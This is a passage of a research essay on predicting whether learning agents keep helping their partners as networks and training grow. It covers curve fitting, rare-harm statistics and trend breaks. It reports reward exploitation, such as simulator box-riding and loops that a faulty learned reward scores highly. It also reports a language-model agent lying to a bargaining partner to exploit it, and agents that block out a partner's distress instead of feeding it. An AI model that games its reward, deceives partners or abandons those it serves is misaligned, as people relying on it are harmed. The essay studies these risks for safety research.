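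The internal model works much like the predictor that Byrnes describes, since it learns only while the caregiver is present and keeps supplying reward afterwards. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left but it reached fewer goals, because it had learned to walk in loops that the faulty model scored highly. So in a sweep with an internalised reward, "training length" covers both how long the agent learns from the real social reward and how long it then trains on its own copy of that reward. Learning from the real reward for longer improved the copy, while training for longer on a poor copy made behaviour worse.

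### Six strategies under one reward

The best-known case of behaviour changing repeatedly under a fixed reward is a game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gets 1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and seekers get the opposite. Agents can move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they aren't directly rewarded for it. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers can't move and nobody scores.

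| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb in | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

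The agents could ride boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, says it didn't know its environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

Hide-and-seek shows that new behaviour can appear after hundreds of millions of episodes under an unchanged reward. It is much weaker evidence about social rewards. Hiders cooperated, with teams of two locking 25% more boxes than a single hider and teams of three locking 36% more. But teammates always received the same reward, so no hider could gain by betraying another. The pressure for new strategies came from the opposing team. An agent that feeds a helpless partner has no such opponent and might go through fewer stages.

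### Partners that keep learning

When several agents learn together, a learning curve records changes in all of them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of selfish agents in a game much like Commons Harvest. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples, and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became so efficient that they depleted the apples. At the low point, they collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random. The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually passed its original level.

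The agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, which left fewer agents picking at any time. Peace declined as the harvest grew. An experimenter who tracked only the harvest could easily mistake its recovery for a sign of restraint or growing concern about the group, although the reward was selfish throughout. A single agent on a smaller map simply improved with training, so the reversals probably came from the agents' effects on one another.

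A partner's learning can make an agent seem less kind when the agent hasn't changed. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) shows mathematically that another agent's update can make a strategy impossible to carry out even if its overall plan is still sound. For example, if the Partner learns to wait somewhere new, a Possessor that still carries food to the old spot will fail to feed it. Testing saved copies of the Possessor with the same fixed partners would separate changes in the Possessor from the effects of its partner's learning.

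Training with fixed partners has its own difficulty, because a longer run gives the agent more time to find their weaknesses. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a language model to play a bargaining game against a frozen copy of a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each round, two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The learner, rewarded only for its own payoff, did poorly for about 50 training steps and then began to exploit its partner, so a 40-step run would have missed the exploitation. It sometimes told the partner that scissors beat rock so that it could claim the more valuable coins.

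Piche and colleagues also compared agents trained on their own payoff with agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs. This is close to comparing an equally weighted social reward with a zero-weight control. When paired with their own type, the selfish agents averaged 27.5 per round and the others 49.9, where the maximum is 50. But an agent trained on the sum earned only 17.5 against a selfish agent, which earned 50.6. In a prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents started out more cooperative than greedy players but lost this cooperation during training. A short run would therefore have made the selfish reward look safer than it was.

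### Plateaus

A flat learning curve may mean that an agent has found the best policy available, or only that it hasn't yet found a better one. Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking, which appeared at about 110 million episodes, to be the final stage of hide-and-seek. The next strategy appeared about 270 million episodes later, so even tripling the training would not have been enough to find it.

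The length of a plateau depends partly on how often the agent tries the alternative by accident. If the Possessor accidentally covered the Partner's face once in 1,000 episodes instead of once in 100, it would help for about 11,000 episodes before switching. The longer plateau would not mean that the reward was safer.

Reward is also a poor guide to whether behaviour has settled. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so both can improve while their scores stay level. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. A social sweep could similarly record how close the agent stays to its partner, how often it looks at the partner and whether it interferes with the partner's signals.

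An experimenter can also write a program that carries out a suspected exploit and calculate the reward it would earn. If the exploit earns more than helping, a plateau of helpful behaviour may well be temporary. This method works only for exploits that somebody has already thought of, so it would have missed box riding.

### An agent that never stops learning

Most sweeps would train an agent for a set time, freeze it and test it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for continual learning, notes that reinforcement learning agents typically stop learning once developers deploy them. Brain-like AGI would keep learning, so the training length in a sweep would only mark when somebody tested the agent, and good behaviour at that point doesn't guarantee good behaviour later.

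The kind of further training also matters. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of language models' alignment as the models trained on new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed them most. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also changed them, but less. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared versions of seven language models from successive stages of training. When the models could see more past rounds of a social dilemma, every version with later training cooperated less on average, and in six of the seven families the drop was larger than in the original model. The stages differ in data and method as well as length, so they are only an analogy for longer training on one reward.

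A sweep could test for such changes by leaving learning switched on. After the usual training, some agents would continue with their partner, while others would spend the same amount of time alone on unrelated work before the partner returned, all with the same reward code as before. If the two groups then helped at different rates, the number of training steps alone would not be enough to predict how an agent behaves.

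Freezing the agent's desires while it keeps learning about the world brings back the problem of concept extrapolation. Freezing its concepts as well would limit what it can learn. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that rules strong enough to keep a network's internal representations nearly constant also impaired its learning of later tasks. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes is uncomfortable with both freezing desires and updating them forever, but he leans towards continued updating, partly because human desires work that way.

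If an agent keeps updating, experimenters need to know where its behaviour is heading as well as what it is at each age. Byrnes sees one advantage in the extreme case of over-sculpting, because people can study the reward function in advance and ask which strategies it favours. The simplest food-sharing world has so few states that an experimenter could calculate the reward-maximising policy exactly. If that policy doesn't feed the Partner but every trained agent still does, longer training may well end the helping. In larger worlds this calculation is impossible, so the experimenter has to estimate the direction from a trend in behaviour.

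## How is a trend fitted, and how well have such trends predicted?

A sweep's forecast depends heavily on the type of curve the experimenter fits to the smaller agents' results. Researchers have tested such forecasts on game scores and language models' success rates, but apparently never on a social behaviour, so we can judge only by analogy how well they would predict helping.

### Power laws, straight lines and S-curves

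Most published trends describe a language model's prediction error, or *loss*, and the usual form is a *power law*, according to Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of more than 50 studies. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the version for computing power:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on training and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below. Each tenfold increase in $C$ shrinks the excess over the floor by the same fraction, which is 21% if $\alpha = 0.1$.

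A *log-linear* law adds a fixed amount to a score for each tenfold increase. It suits a score with no upper limit.

A helping rate has limits at 0 and 1, and a log-linear law will eventually cross one of them. An S-shaped curve avoids this. The commonest type, the logistic curve, adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of helping:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_{10} N$$

where $p$ is the helping rate and $N$ the network size. If $b = 0.37$, a tenfold larger network raises a helping rate of 50% by 9 percentage points, but a rate of 95% by only 1.5.

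Some evidence suggests that learning agents' success rates follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve when an outcome is yes or no. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied CoinRun, a game in which the agent either collects a coin or gets nothing. For the best network at each computing budget, a tenfold increase in computation cut the ratio of failures to successes to about 40% of its previous value in the easy version and 33% in the hard one. A power law in that ratio is equivalent to a logistic curve in the success rate, plotted against the logarithm of computation. But they left out data from before the success rate reached two thirds, so CoinRun tests only the upper part of the curve.

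### A worked example

In an invented example, agents with one social reward are tested at four network sizes, each ten times the last. They help in 62%, 70%, 77% and 83% of the emergencies in which they could. The log-odds of helping are 0.49, 0.85, 1.21 and 1.59, a rise of about 0.37 per step. If this trend continues for three more steps, the log-odds reach about 2.7, which is a helping rate of 94%.

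Now compare this curve with a straight line, and with an S-curve that levels off at 88%:

$$p = \frac{0.88}{1+e^{-(0.84+0.58x)}}$$

where $x$ is the number of tenfold increases over the smallest network.

| Network size | Observed | Straight line | S-curve up to 100% | S-curve up to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 77% | 76.5% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
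| 1,000 | 83% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| 10,000 | | 90.5% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| 100,000 | | 97.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| 1,000,000 | | 104.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |

The straight line misses each observation by half a percentage point but eventually predicts help in more than 100% of emergencies. The curve with the 88% ceiling is never off by more than 1.2 points. If the experimenter observed 400 independent emergencies at each size, chance alone would typically shift each rate by about two points, so the data could not rule this curve out. Ruling it out would take roughly 2,500 emergencies per size. At the largest size, the partner goes without help in 13% of emergencies on this curve and 6% on the other curve.

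A ceiling below 100% is plausible. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.2 on its partner's payoff and 0.8 on its own, and that in some rescues it would lose 1 point and the partner would gain 3. The agent values the partner's gain at 0.6 and its own loss at 0.8, so a perfectly competent agent would refuse. If 12% of emergencies were like this, helping would level off at 88%. In a simple world, the experimenter can calculate the ceiling from the reward function instead of estimating it from the data.

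### Forecasts of game-playing skill

Zheng and colleagues used small runs to predict the best training settings for large ones, and they also tried to predict the large runs' performance. Their agents played Starpilot, in which the player flies through a level shooting enemies, and Craftax, a much harder game with a series of levels to fight through. The researchers trained networks of several sizes, with ten seeds each, at five computing budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, and estimated the best performance achievable at each budget. They then extended the trend to $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ operations.

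The standard measure, *mean episode return*, is the average total reward per episode. In Starpilot, a trend in this measure fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax the trend did not fit. This is because reward need not rise in proportion to skill. Hilton and colleagues point out that a Starpilot agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a return of 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20.

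Zheng and colleagues got much better forecasts from *Elo*, the rating system of competitive chess. To rate agents that play alone, they gave every agent the same 1,024 test levels. For each pair, the agent with the higher return on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win. The ratings are chosen so that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two agents' ratings and an agent that moves at random has a rating of zero. The trend was log-linear. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough to win about 80% of levels against an agent with a tenth of the computation.

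| Game and computation | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, $10^{18}$ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax, $10^{18}$ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 points |
| Starpilot, $10^{19}$ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax, $10^{19}$ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 points |

An error of 11 points means that an imaginary agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one on 61% of levels instead of 50%. That is a good forecast for a budget a hundred times the largest in the fit. But both agents at $10^{19}$ fell short of their predicted ratings, by about 80 Elo each. In Craftax, among agents of the size the trend recommended, the last tenfold increase in budget brought 123 points instead of 224. Progress may have been levelling off, or the predicted size or settings may have been slightly wrong. With only one network size per game at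 that budget, we can't tell which.

Elo had already worked for agents that play against each other. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that AlphaZero's playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago followed a power law in network size and computation. For single-player games, Hilton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic performance*, the least computation that would train any network in the same family to an equal return. If reaching a return of 15 takes at least $10^{15}$ operations, every agent with that return has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$. This smooths out the uneven reward and shows how large a network to use for a given amount of computation. It can't predict a return that no agent has reached, because nobody knows how much computation that return would take.

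### Why a relative score is not enough

Elo ranks agents against one another, and a safety case needs to know how often an agent does something harmful. An experimenter could give agents an Elo rating for kindness by putting each pair through the same emergencies and awarding a win to an agent that helps when the other doesn't. With a yes-or-no outcome, the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

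where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two helping rates. An agent that fails its partner 2% of the time would therefore win 51% of contests against one that fails 4% of the time. An agent that fails 50% of the time would also win 51% against one that fails 52% of the time. Both gaps come to about 7 Elo points, although the first agent has halved the number of abandoned partners and the second has barely improved.

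Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has no direct meaning in terms of the task and may be a poor guide where the rewards themselves matter. They could predict which agent would do better, and roughly by how much, but their forecasts of an absolute quantity failed. Their success is therefore only partly encouraging for a social sweep.

### One skill replaces another

A smooth overall trend can also hide a change in what agents do. In Craftax, the larger of two networks was ahead with $10^{14}$ operations of training, behind with $3 \times 10^{14}$, and ahead again by $10^{15}$.

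Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this results from the design of the game. On most levels, an agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next. On the first level, the door is open from the start but hard to reach because it is inside a mountain. Agents first learned to fight. Later they learned to reach the door and stopped fighting, even though fighting still earned reward. Because they replaced one skill with another, they did not need a larger network to hold both, and the smaller network could gather more experience with the same amount of computation. The agents' success rates support this explanation, since entering the dungeon became common just as defeating enemies became rarer. Zheng and colleagues compare the change in behaviour to *ray interference*, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

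An agent could stop helping even as its total reward rises. For example, an agent rewarded for its own meals and its partner's might learn to share nearby food, then discover a distant orchard and stop returning to its partner. An Elo rating based on total reward would rise too, so an experimenter would see the decline in helping only by plotting it separately.

Routine data cleaning could also hide such a change. Zheng and colleagues left the $10^{14}$ runs out of their fit for Craftax's training settings because of this irregularity, and Hilton and colleagues excluded the first sixty-fourth of training in most of their games. Early training often follows a different pattern, so excluding it improves the fit, but in a social sweep it may contain the only example of agents giving up a social behaviour. Experimenters should decide what to exclude before seeing the results, and publish the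 excluded points.

### S-curves in language models

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses success rates, so researchers there have tested S-curves directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a curve with an adjustable ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one training run on mathematics problems closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000 hours. The study also found that some training methods that lead with small amounts of computation fall behind with large amounts. By analogy, the social reward that produces the most helping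 in small agents may not have the highest ceiling.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, fits an S-curve to the scores of language-model agents that work on a task for 12 hours and learn from feedback. The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in scores averaged over 134 tasks, and a fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within one point on a 100-point scale. Two features of the study weaken it as a precedent for a social sweep. First, each agent's score is the best it has achieved so far, so it can never fall, whereas the amount an agent helps others can go down. Second, the curves for single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps that disappear in the average, and a sweep in one small world is more like a single task than an average of 134.

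EdgeBench also shows that the data may not be enough to identify the exact curve. The scores clearly bend, since a log-linear law had a typical error of 0.717 points, compared with 0.390 to 0.404 for four types of S-curve. But those four fit about equally well, and they differ mainly in how they approach their ceilings.

A long enough training run can show whether performance levels off or keeps growing steadily. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus about 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 training steps, a log-linear law and an S-curve were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The mathematics model kept improving in line with the log-linear law, while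 the other levelled off in line with the S-curve, so a small addition to the training data changed which curve was right. Forecasts for mathematics were also more reliable than forecasts for coding and planning, so a good forecast of helping in one world would not guarantee a good forecast in another.

A fit can support a ranking even when its exact values vary between settings. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted power laws to minus the logarithm of the success rate, which gives another type of S-curve. They compared the benefit of adding new environments, new tasks and repeated attempts at old tasks. New environments helped most and repeated attempts least in all 21 settings, but the exponents varied. They therefore claim the order but not the exact values. Similarly, a sweep of two social rewards might show that helping holds up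 better under one than the other long before it could give a rate for either.

### How far a held-out scale reaches

A held-out scale is a fair test only if the experimenter writes down the forecast before seeing the result. If the forecast fails and the experimenter switches to a curve that fits the new point, that point has become part of the fit, and the new curve must be tested on another held-out scale.

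Held-out data can help choose between curves. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) measures how many steps ahead language models learn to reason without writing the steps down. A curve that levels off predicted later training better than a power law did. The power law's errors were 1.4 times as large for one model and 24 times as large for another. One of the models reached 75 steps, and its estimated limit was 82.

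But the test checks the trend only as far as the held-out scale. In the worked example, an agent one step beyond the data should help 87.5% of the time on one S-curve and 84.4% on the other, a gap that a small test could easily miss. Three steps beyond the data, the gap is almost 7 points. Khatri and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and EdgeBench tested forecasts at about twice the largest scale in the fit, and only Zheng and colleagues went as far as a hundred times that scale.

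Longer forecasts also magnify small errors in the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted curves to several independent samples, each of 128 runs on networks with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimated floor, the level at which the curve flattens out, varied widely between samples. The floor becomes clear only when the curve begins to flatten. A social sweep would have the same problem estimating the ceiling on helping, which is the number that matters most for a very capable agent.

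### Seeds and prediction intervals

A thousand test episodes with one trained agent show how that agent behaves, but not how an agent trained from another seed would behave. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that in random-reward training the units of replication are the seeds, not the test questions. A behaviour that appears in none of eight training runs could still appear in up to about 37% of all runs.

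Results from a few seeds can also look more consistent than they are. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty in an average result fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the uncertainty was larger with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. Comparing how many seeds learn a behaviour takes far more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates that, on its small maze task, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of seeds that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and detecting a difference of 5 would take 369. A sweep that measures what share of agents become reliable helpers might need similar numbers.

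How an experimenter averages the seeds also matters. Zheng and colleagues used the *interquartile mean*, which gives a steadier trend in skill by dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs. Using it for a social behaviour would be a serious mistake, because the worst quarter could contain every agent that harms its partner, and seeds may split into two groups with nothing in between.

A forecast also needs a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the new result with a stated probability. Suppose that the worked example has 20 agents at each size and that their log-odds of helping have a standard deviation of 0.67. Where the typical agent helps 80% of the time, about two thirds of agents would then fall between 67% and 89%. If the S-curve up to 100% is correct, the 95% interval three steps further on is

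- 89% to 96% for the typical agent of that size
- 77% to 98% for a single new agent.

Anyone who plans to build one agent needs the second interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against resampling the data, refitting the curve many times and reporting the spread, a common method that gives only the first interval. It recommends recording how far actual forecasts missed along the relevant axis. In a sweep of network size, the experimenter would hold out the results for the larger agents, predict them from the smaller agents' results and use the errors to set the interval's width.

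Both intervals assume that the chosen curve is correct. The S-curve with the 88% ceiling also fits the data, but it predicts 87% for the typical agent, which is outside the first interval. The experimenter should therefore report the forecasts of every curve that fits.

### Plotting behaviour against competence

Network size is a convenient horizontal axis, but agents with equally large networks can differ greatly in skill, as Wang and colleagues' wide and deep networks did. Hilton and colleagues found that results for wider and deeper networks agreed better when they measured size by operations per decision instead of parameters. Since operations per decision still measure computation rather than skill, a sweep should also plot helping against competence, which can be measured using the agents rewarded only for their partner's welfare.

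This allows a two-stage forecast, from computation to competence and then from competence to behaviour. Elo suits the first stage, where a relative score is not a problem. Zheng and colleagues' error of 80 Elo points is about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in computation. If each tenfold increase raises the log-odds of helping by 0.37, that error would shift a helping rate of 90% by only about one percentage point.

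The second stage is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined data on language models and found that the relationship between their loss and their scores on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. An experimenter may therefore be able to predict quite precisely how competent the next agent will be without being able to predict how it will behave.

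*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats competence as several hidden abilities, inferred from a model's scores on many tests. Nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals contained the observed scores. The width of the intervals came mainly from real variation between models and much less from error in estimating the curve, so more data would not narrow them much.

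### Harm too rare to observe

An agent that helps in 94% of emergencies may ignore its partner in the other 6%, or it may occasionally attack. Ignoring and attacking need separate measures, and attacks may be too rare to appear in a sweep. Suppose an agent commits no harmful act in 300 independent episodes. With a true harm rate of $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{300}$, which is still 5% when $r$ is about 1%. The result is therefore compatible with a rate that would produce about 10,000 harmful acts in a million episodes.

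Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. An experimenter would need about 30,000 episodes without the behavior being tested for to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

Clean test results are most informative when the harm being tested for is fairly common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that after 520 clean tests, a harm rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times better supported than a rate of 0.1%. Searching for harm can be much more efficient than running more random tests. Kaur gives the example of a search that would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such search fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary tests for harm at a rate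 of 0.1%. In a social sweep, the experimenter could search for situations that make an agent abandon its partner, for example by varying how much the agent must give up to rescue it. The search has to distinguish good agents from bad ones, so one that succeeds against every agent would be uninformative.

Trends are especially hard to fit when harm is rare, because the experimenter may observe no harm at any size. Suppose that the harm rate is 0.01% in the smallest network and triples with each step, to 0.03%, 0.09% and 0.27%. An experimenter who runs 300 episodes at each of these four sizes has a 30% chance of seeing no harm at all. If the tripling continues, an agent three steps beyond the largest of these networks would do harm in about 7% of episodes.

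Probabilities of misbehavior contain more information than counts of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a language model was to misbehave in response to each query, including queries where it usually behaved well. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst response to expect from a much larger set of queries. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse tests.

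Those forecasts were for more queries to the same model, not for larger models. But many game-playing agents also choose their actions at random from learned probabilities, so an experimenter could record the probability of a harmful action in every episode, even when the agent does something else. If that probability rose from one in a million to one in 10,000 as networks grew, the experimenter could see the trend before seeing any harm. The method works only for actions the experimenter already recognises as harmful.

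## Why does behaviour break from a trend, and can a break be foreseen?

Suppose an agent's partner cries when it is hungry. Each bout of crying lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The agent can feed the partner at the start of a bout, which takes 12 points of effort and ends the crying until the next bout. Or it can build a soundproof barrier, which takes 15 points once and nothing afterwards.

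An agent that looks one bout ahead expects to lose 20 points by ignoring the cries, 15 by building the barrier and 12 by feeding the partner, so it feeds the partner. An agent that looks two bouts ahead expects to lose 40, 15 and 24 points from the same choices, so it builds the barrier, and its partner goes hungry from then on.

Planning depth in the table is measured in steps, and each bout starts when the previous one ends. The cost of feeding includes the minimum cost of dealing with whatever part of the second bout the agent can foresee.

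| Planning depth | Ignore | Feed | Barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 15 | Ignore |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | Ignore |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 15 | Feed |
| 22 | 22 | 14 | 15 | Feed |
| 24 | 24 | 16 | 15 | Barrier |
| 40 | 40 | 24 | 15 | Barrier |

An experimenter who tested depths of 5, 10 and 20 steps would see helping rise from 0% to 100%, and any sensible curve fitted to those results would predict continued helping at greater depths. The experimenter could not foresee the break from the helping rate, because it stays at 100% from 13 to 22 steps.

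Patience matters as well as depth. Suppose the bouts start 200 steps apart and the discount factor is 0.99. Feeding the partner at every bout, forever, then costs

$$\frac{12}{1-0.99^{200}} \approx 13.9$$

which is less than the barrier, so the agent keeps helping however far ahead it plans. At a discount factor of 0.999 the cost is about 66, and the barrier pays easily. A sweep of impatient agents could therefore find no break at any depth, and a more patient agent with the same social reward would still build the barrier.

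### When the reward depends on belief

The barrier increases the agent's total reward because that reward depends on sound. Byrnes thinks human social drives work differently, and in *Reward Function Design* he illustrates this with a spider. If the brain's reward function responded only to the sight of a spider, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes. They don't, because the belief that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. Likewise, an agent whose reward depends on its belief about the partner's distress gains nothing from a barrier. It would lose 15 points for the barrier and keep losing a point a step, because it would still know that its partner was hungry.

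But such an agent has a reason to avoid the thought. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone who is suffering:

- The observer doesn't think about the person.
- The observer pays attention without seeing a person, for example by looking at a deformity instead of the face, or by regarding the sufferer as an automaton.
- The observer sees the person as an enemy, so the suffering seems good.
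- The person seems unimportant, which weakens the sympathy.
- The observer believes the person is fine.

The desire to look away from suffering also gives people a motive to slip into any of these states, and Byrnes thinks they do so in practice through motivated reasoning. On this account, people dehumanize others partly to avoid feeling bad.

Avoiding the thought may also lose the agent fewer points than building a barrier. If turning its attention elsewhere loses it 3 points a bout, the agent does better by doing that than by feeding the partner, even when it looks only one bout ahead. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend. He suggests that Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate, that anxiety pulls attention back against a person's will, and that love and an innate drive to think about other people also help. A sweep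 that tested Sympathy Reward alone would leave out these other influences and might find more avoidance than the full set of drives would produce. The balance between avoiding and attending could also shift with capability if a more capable agent were better at directing its own attention.

### A new option comes within reach

Deeper planning is only one way an option like the barrier can become available. A larger network may be able to learn a building technique that a smaller one can't, and longer training gives an agent more chances to discover it. The abrupt failures that Pan and colleagues found in larger networks fit this pattern. So do the successive strategies in hide-and-seek, where Baker and colleagues found that scale was critical to how far their agents progressed.

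What an agent already knows also affects when an option becomes available to it. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. Its agents began with general knowledge and refined "playbooks" of strategy as they played. They quickly reached the kind of tool use that had taken the original agents many millions of episodes. How long one type of learner trains before breaking from a trend is therefore a poor guide to when another type will.

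### Two stable patterns of play

Behaviour can also change abruptly when no new option appears. In the Stag Hunt, for example, players get 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone. If both hunt or both forage, neither gains by switching alone, so both patterns are *equilibria*, meaning they sustain themselves once established.

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe how a pair settles into hunting or foraging. Each player starts with an estimate of how likely the other is to hunt, acts on it, and updates it after seeing what the other does. If both estimates start above the threshold at which hunting becomes the better choice, each player sees the other hunt, grows more confident and keeps hunting. If both start below it, both players forage and grow more doubtful that the other will hunt. If starting estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, both players start above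 the threshold in 6% of selfish pairs (threshold 75%) and 39% of prosocial pairs (threshold 37.5%).

In two of their grid games, where players chase a moving stag or wait for plants to ripen, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that the policies that mattered were always cooperating and never cooperating. In a third game, where players extend a joint streak for as long as they are willing to risk it, payoffs changed much more smoothly with risk and social weight. That game has a stable level of cooperation for each length of streak. An experimenter can therefore get some idea of whether to expect a break by checking whether partial cooperation is stable.

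Exploration, the tendency to try actions that don't currently look best, can remove an equilibrium altogether. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed learners that favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. For two selfish players in the Stag Hunt, their equation for a stable hunting rate $p$ becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4p-3)/\delta}}$$

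where $\delta$ is the exploration rate and $4p-3$ is how much better hunting is than foraging when the partner hunts with probability $p$. A pair that starts out hunting then settles at these rates:

| Exploration rate | Hunting rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | nearly 100% |
| 0.20 | 99% |
| 0.27 | 95% |
| 0.28 | nearly 0% |

The hunting equilibrium disappears as the rate rises from 0.27 to 0.28, and the pair switches to foraging. Returning the rate to 0.27 doesn't restore hunting, because foraging is also stable at that rate. This is *hysteresis*, in which behaviour depends on a setting's past values as well as its present one. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) works through a similar case. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) proposes using the effect deliberately to push a population past a tipping point, so that it abandons a wasteful technology and doesn't return to it when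 the pressure stops.

Agents often explore more early in training than later. If two players in the Stag Hunt reduce their exploration slowly, their social weight determines where they end up. With a weight of $w$ on the partner's payoff, the advantage of hunting becomes $4p-3+3w$. Under heavy exploration $p$ is close to one half, so the advantage is about $3w-1$. The pair drifts towards foraging if $w$ is below one third and towards hunting if it is above. Two sweeps with weights of 0.32 and 0.35 could therefore give opposite results. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a phase of exploration can multiply the players' eventual payoffs by any factor in some games and divide them by any factor in others.

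Players' expectations of each other can also decide the outcome, as the path-dependent crossover in Albarracin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma suggested. So can variables unrelated to social motives, such as learning rate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studied populations of selfish learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but when learning rates varied, they settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the highest possible payoffs. The transition grew sharper as the population grew. An isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection, so an experimenter who tested only pairs could miss the cooperative outcome.

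### The agent outgrows its partner

People may treat each other well partly because others can catch and punish them. If so, good behaviour could end when an agent becomes much more powerful than those around it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

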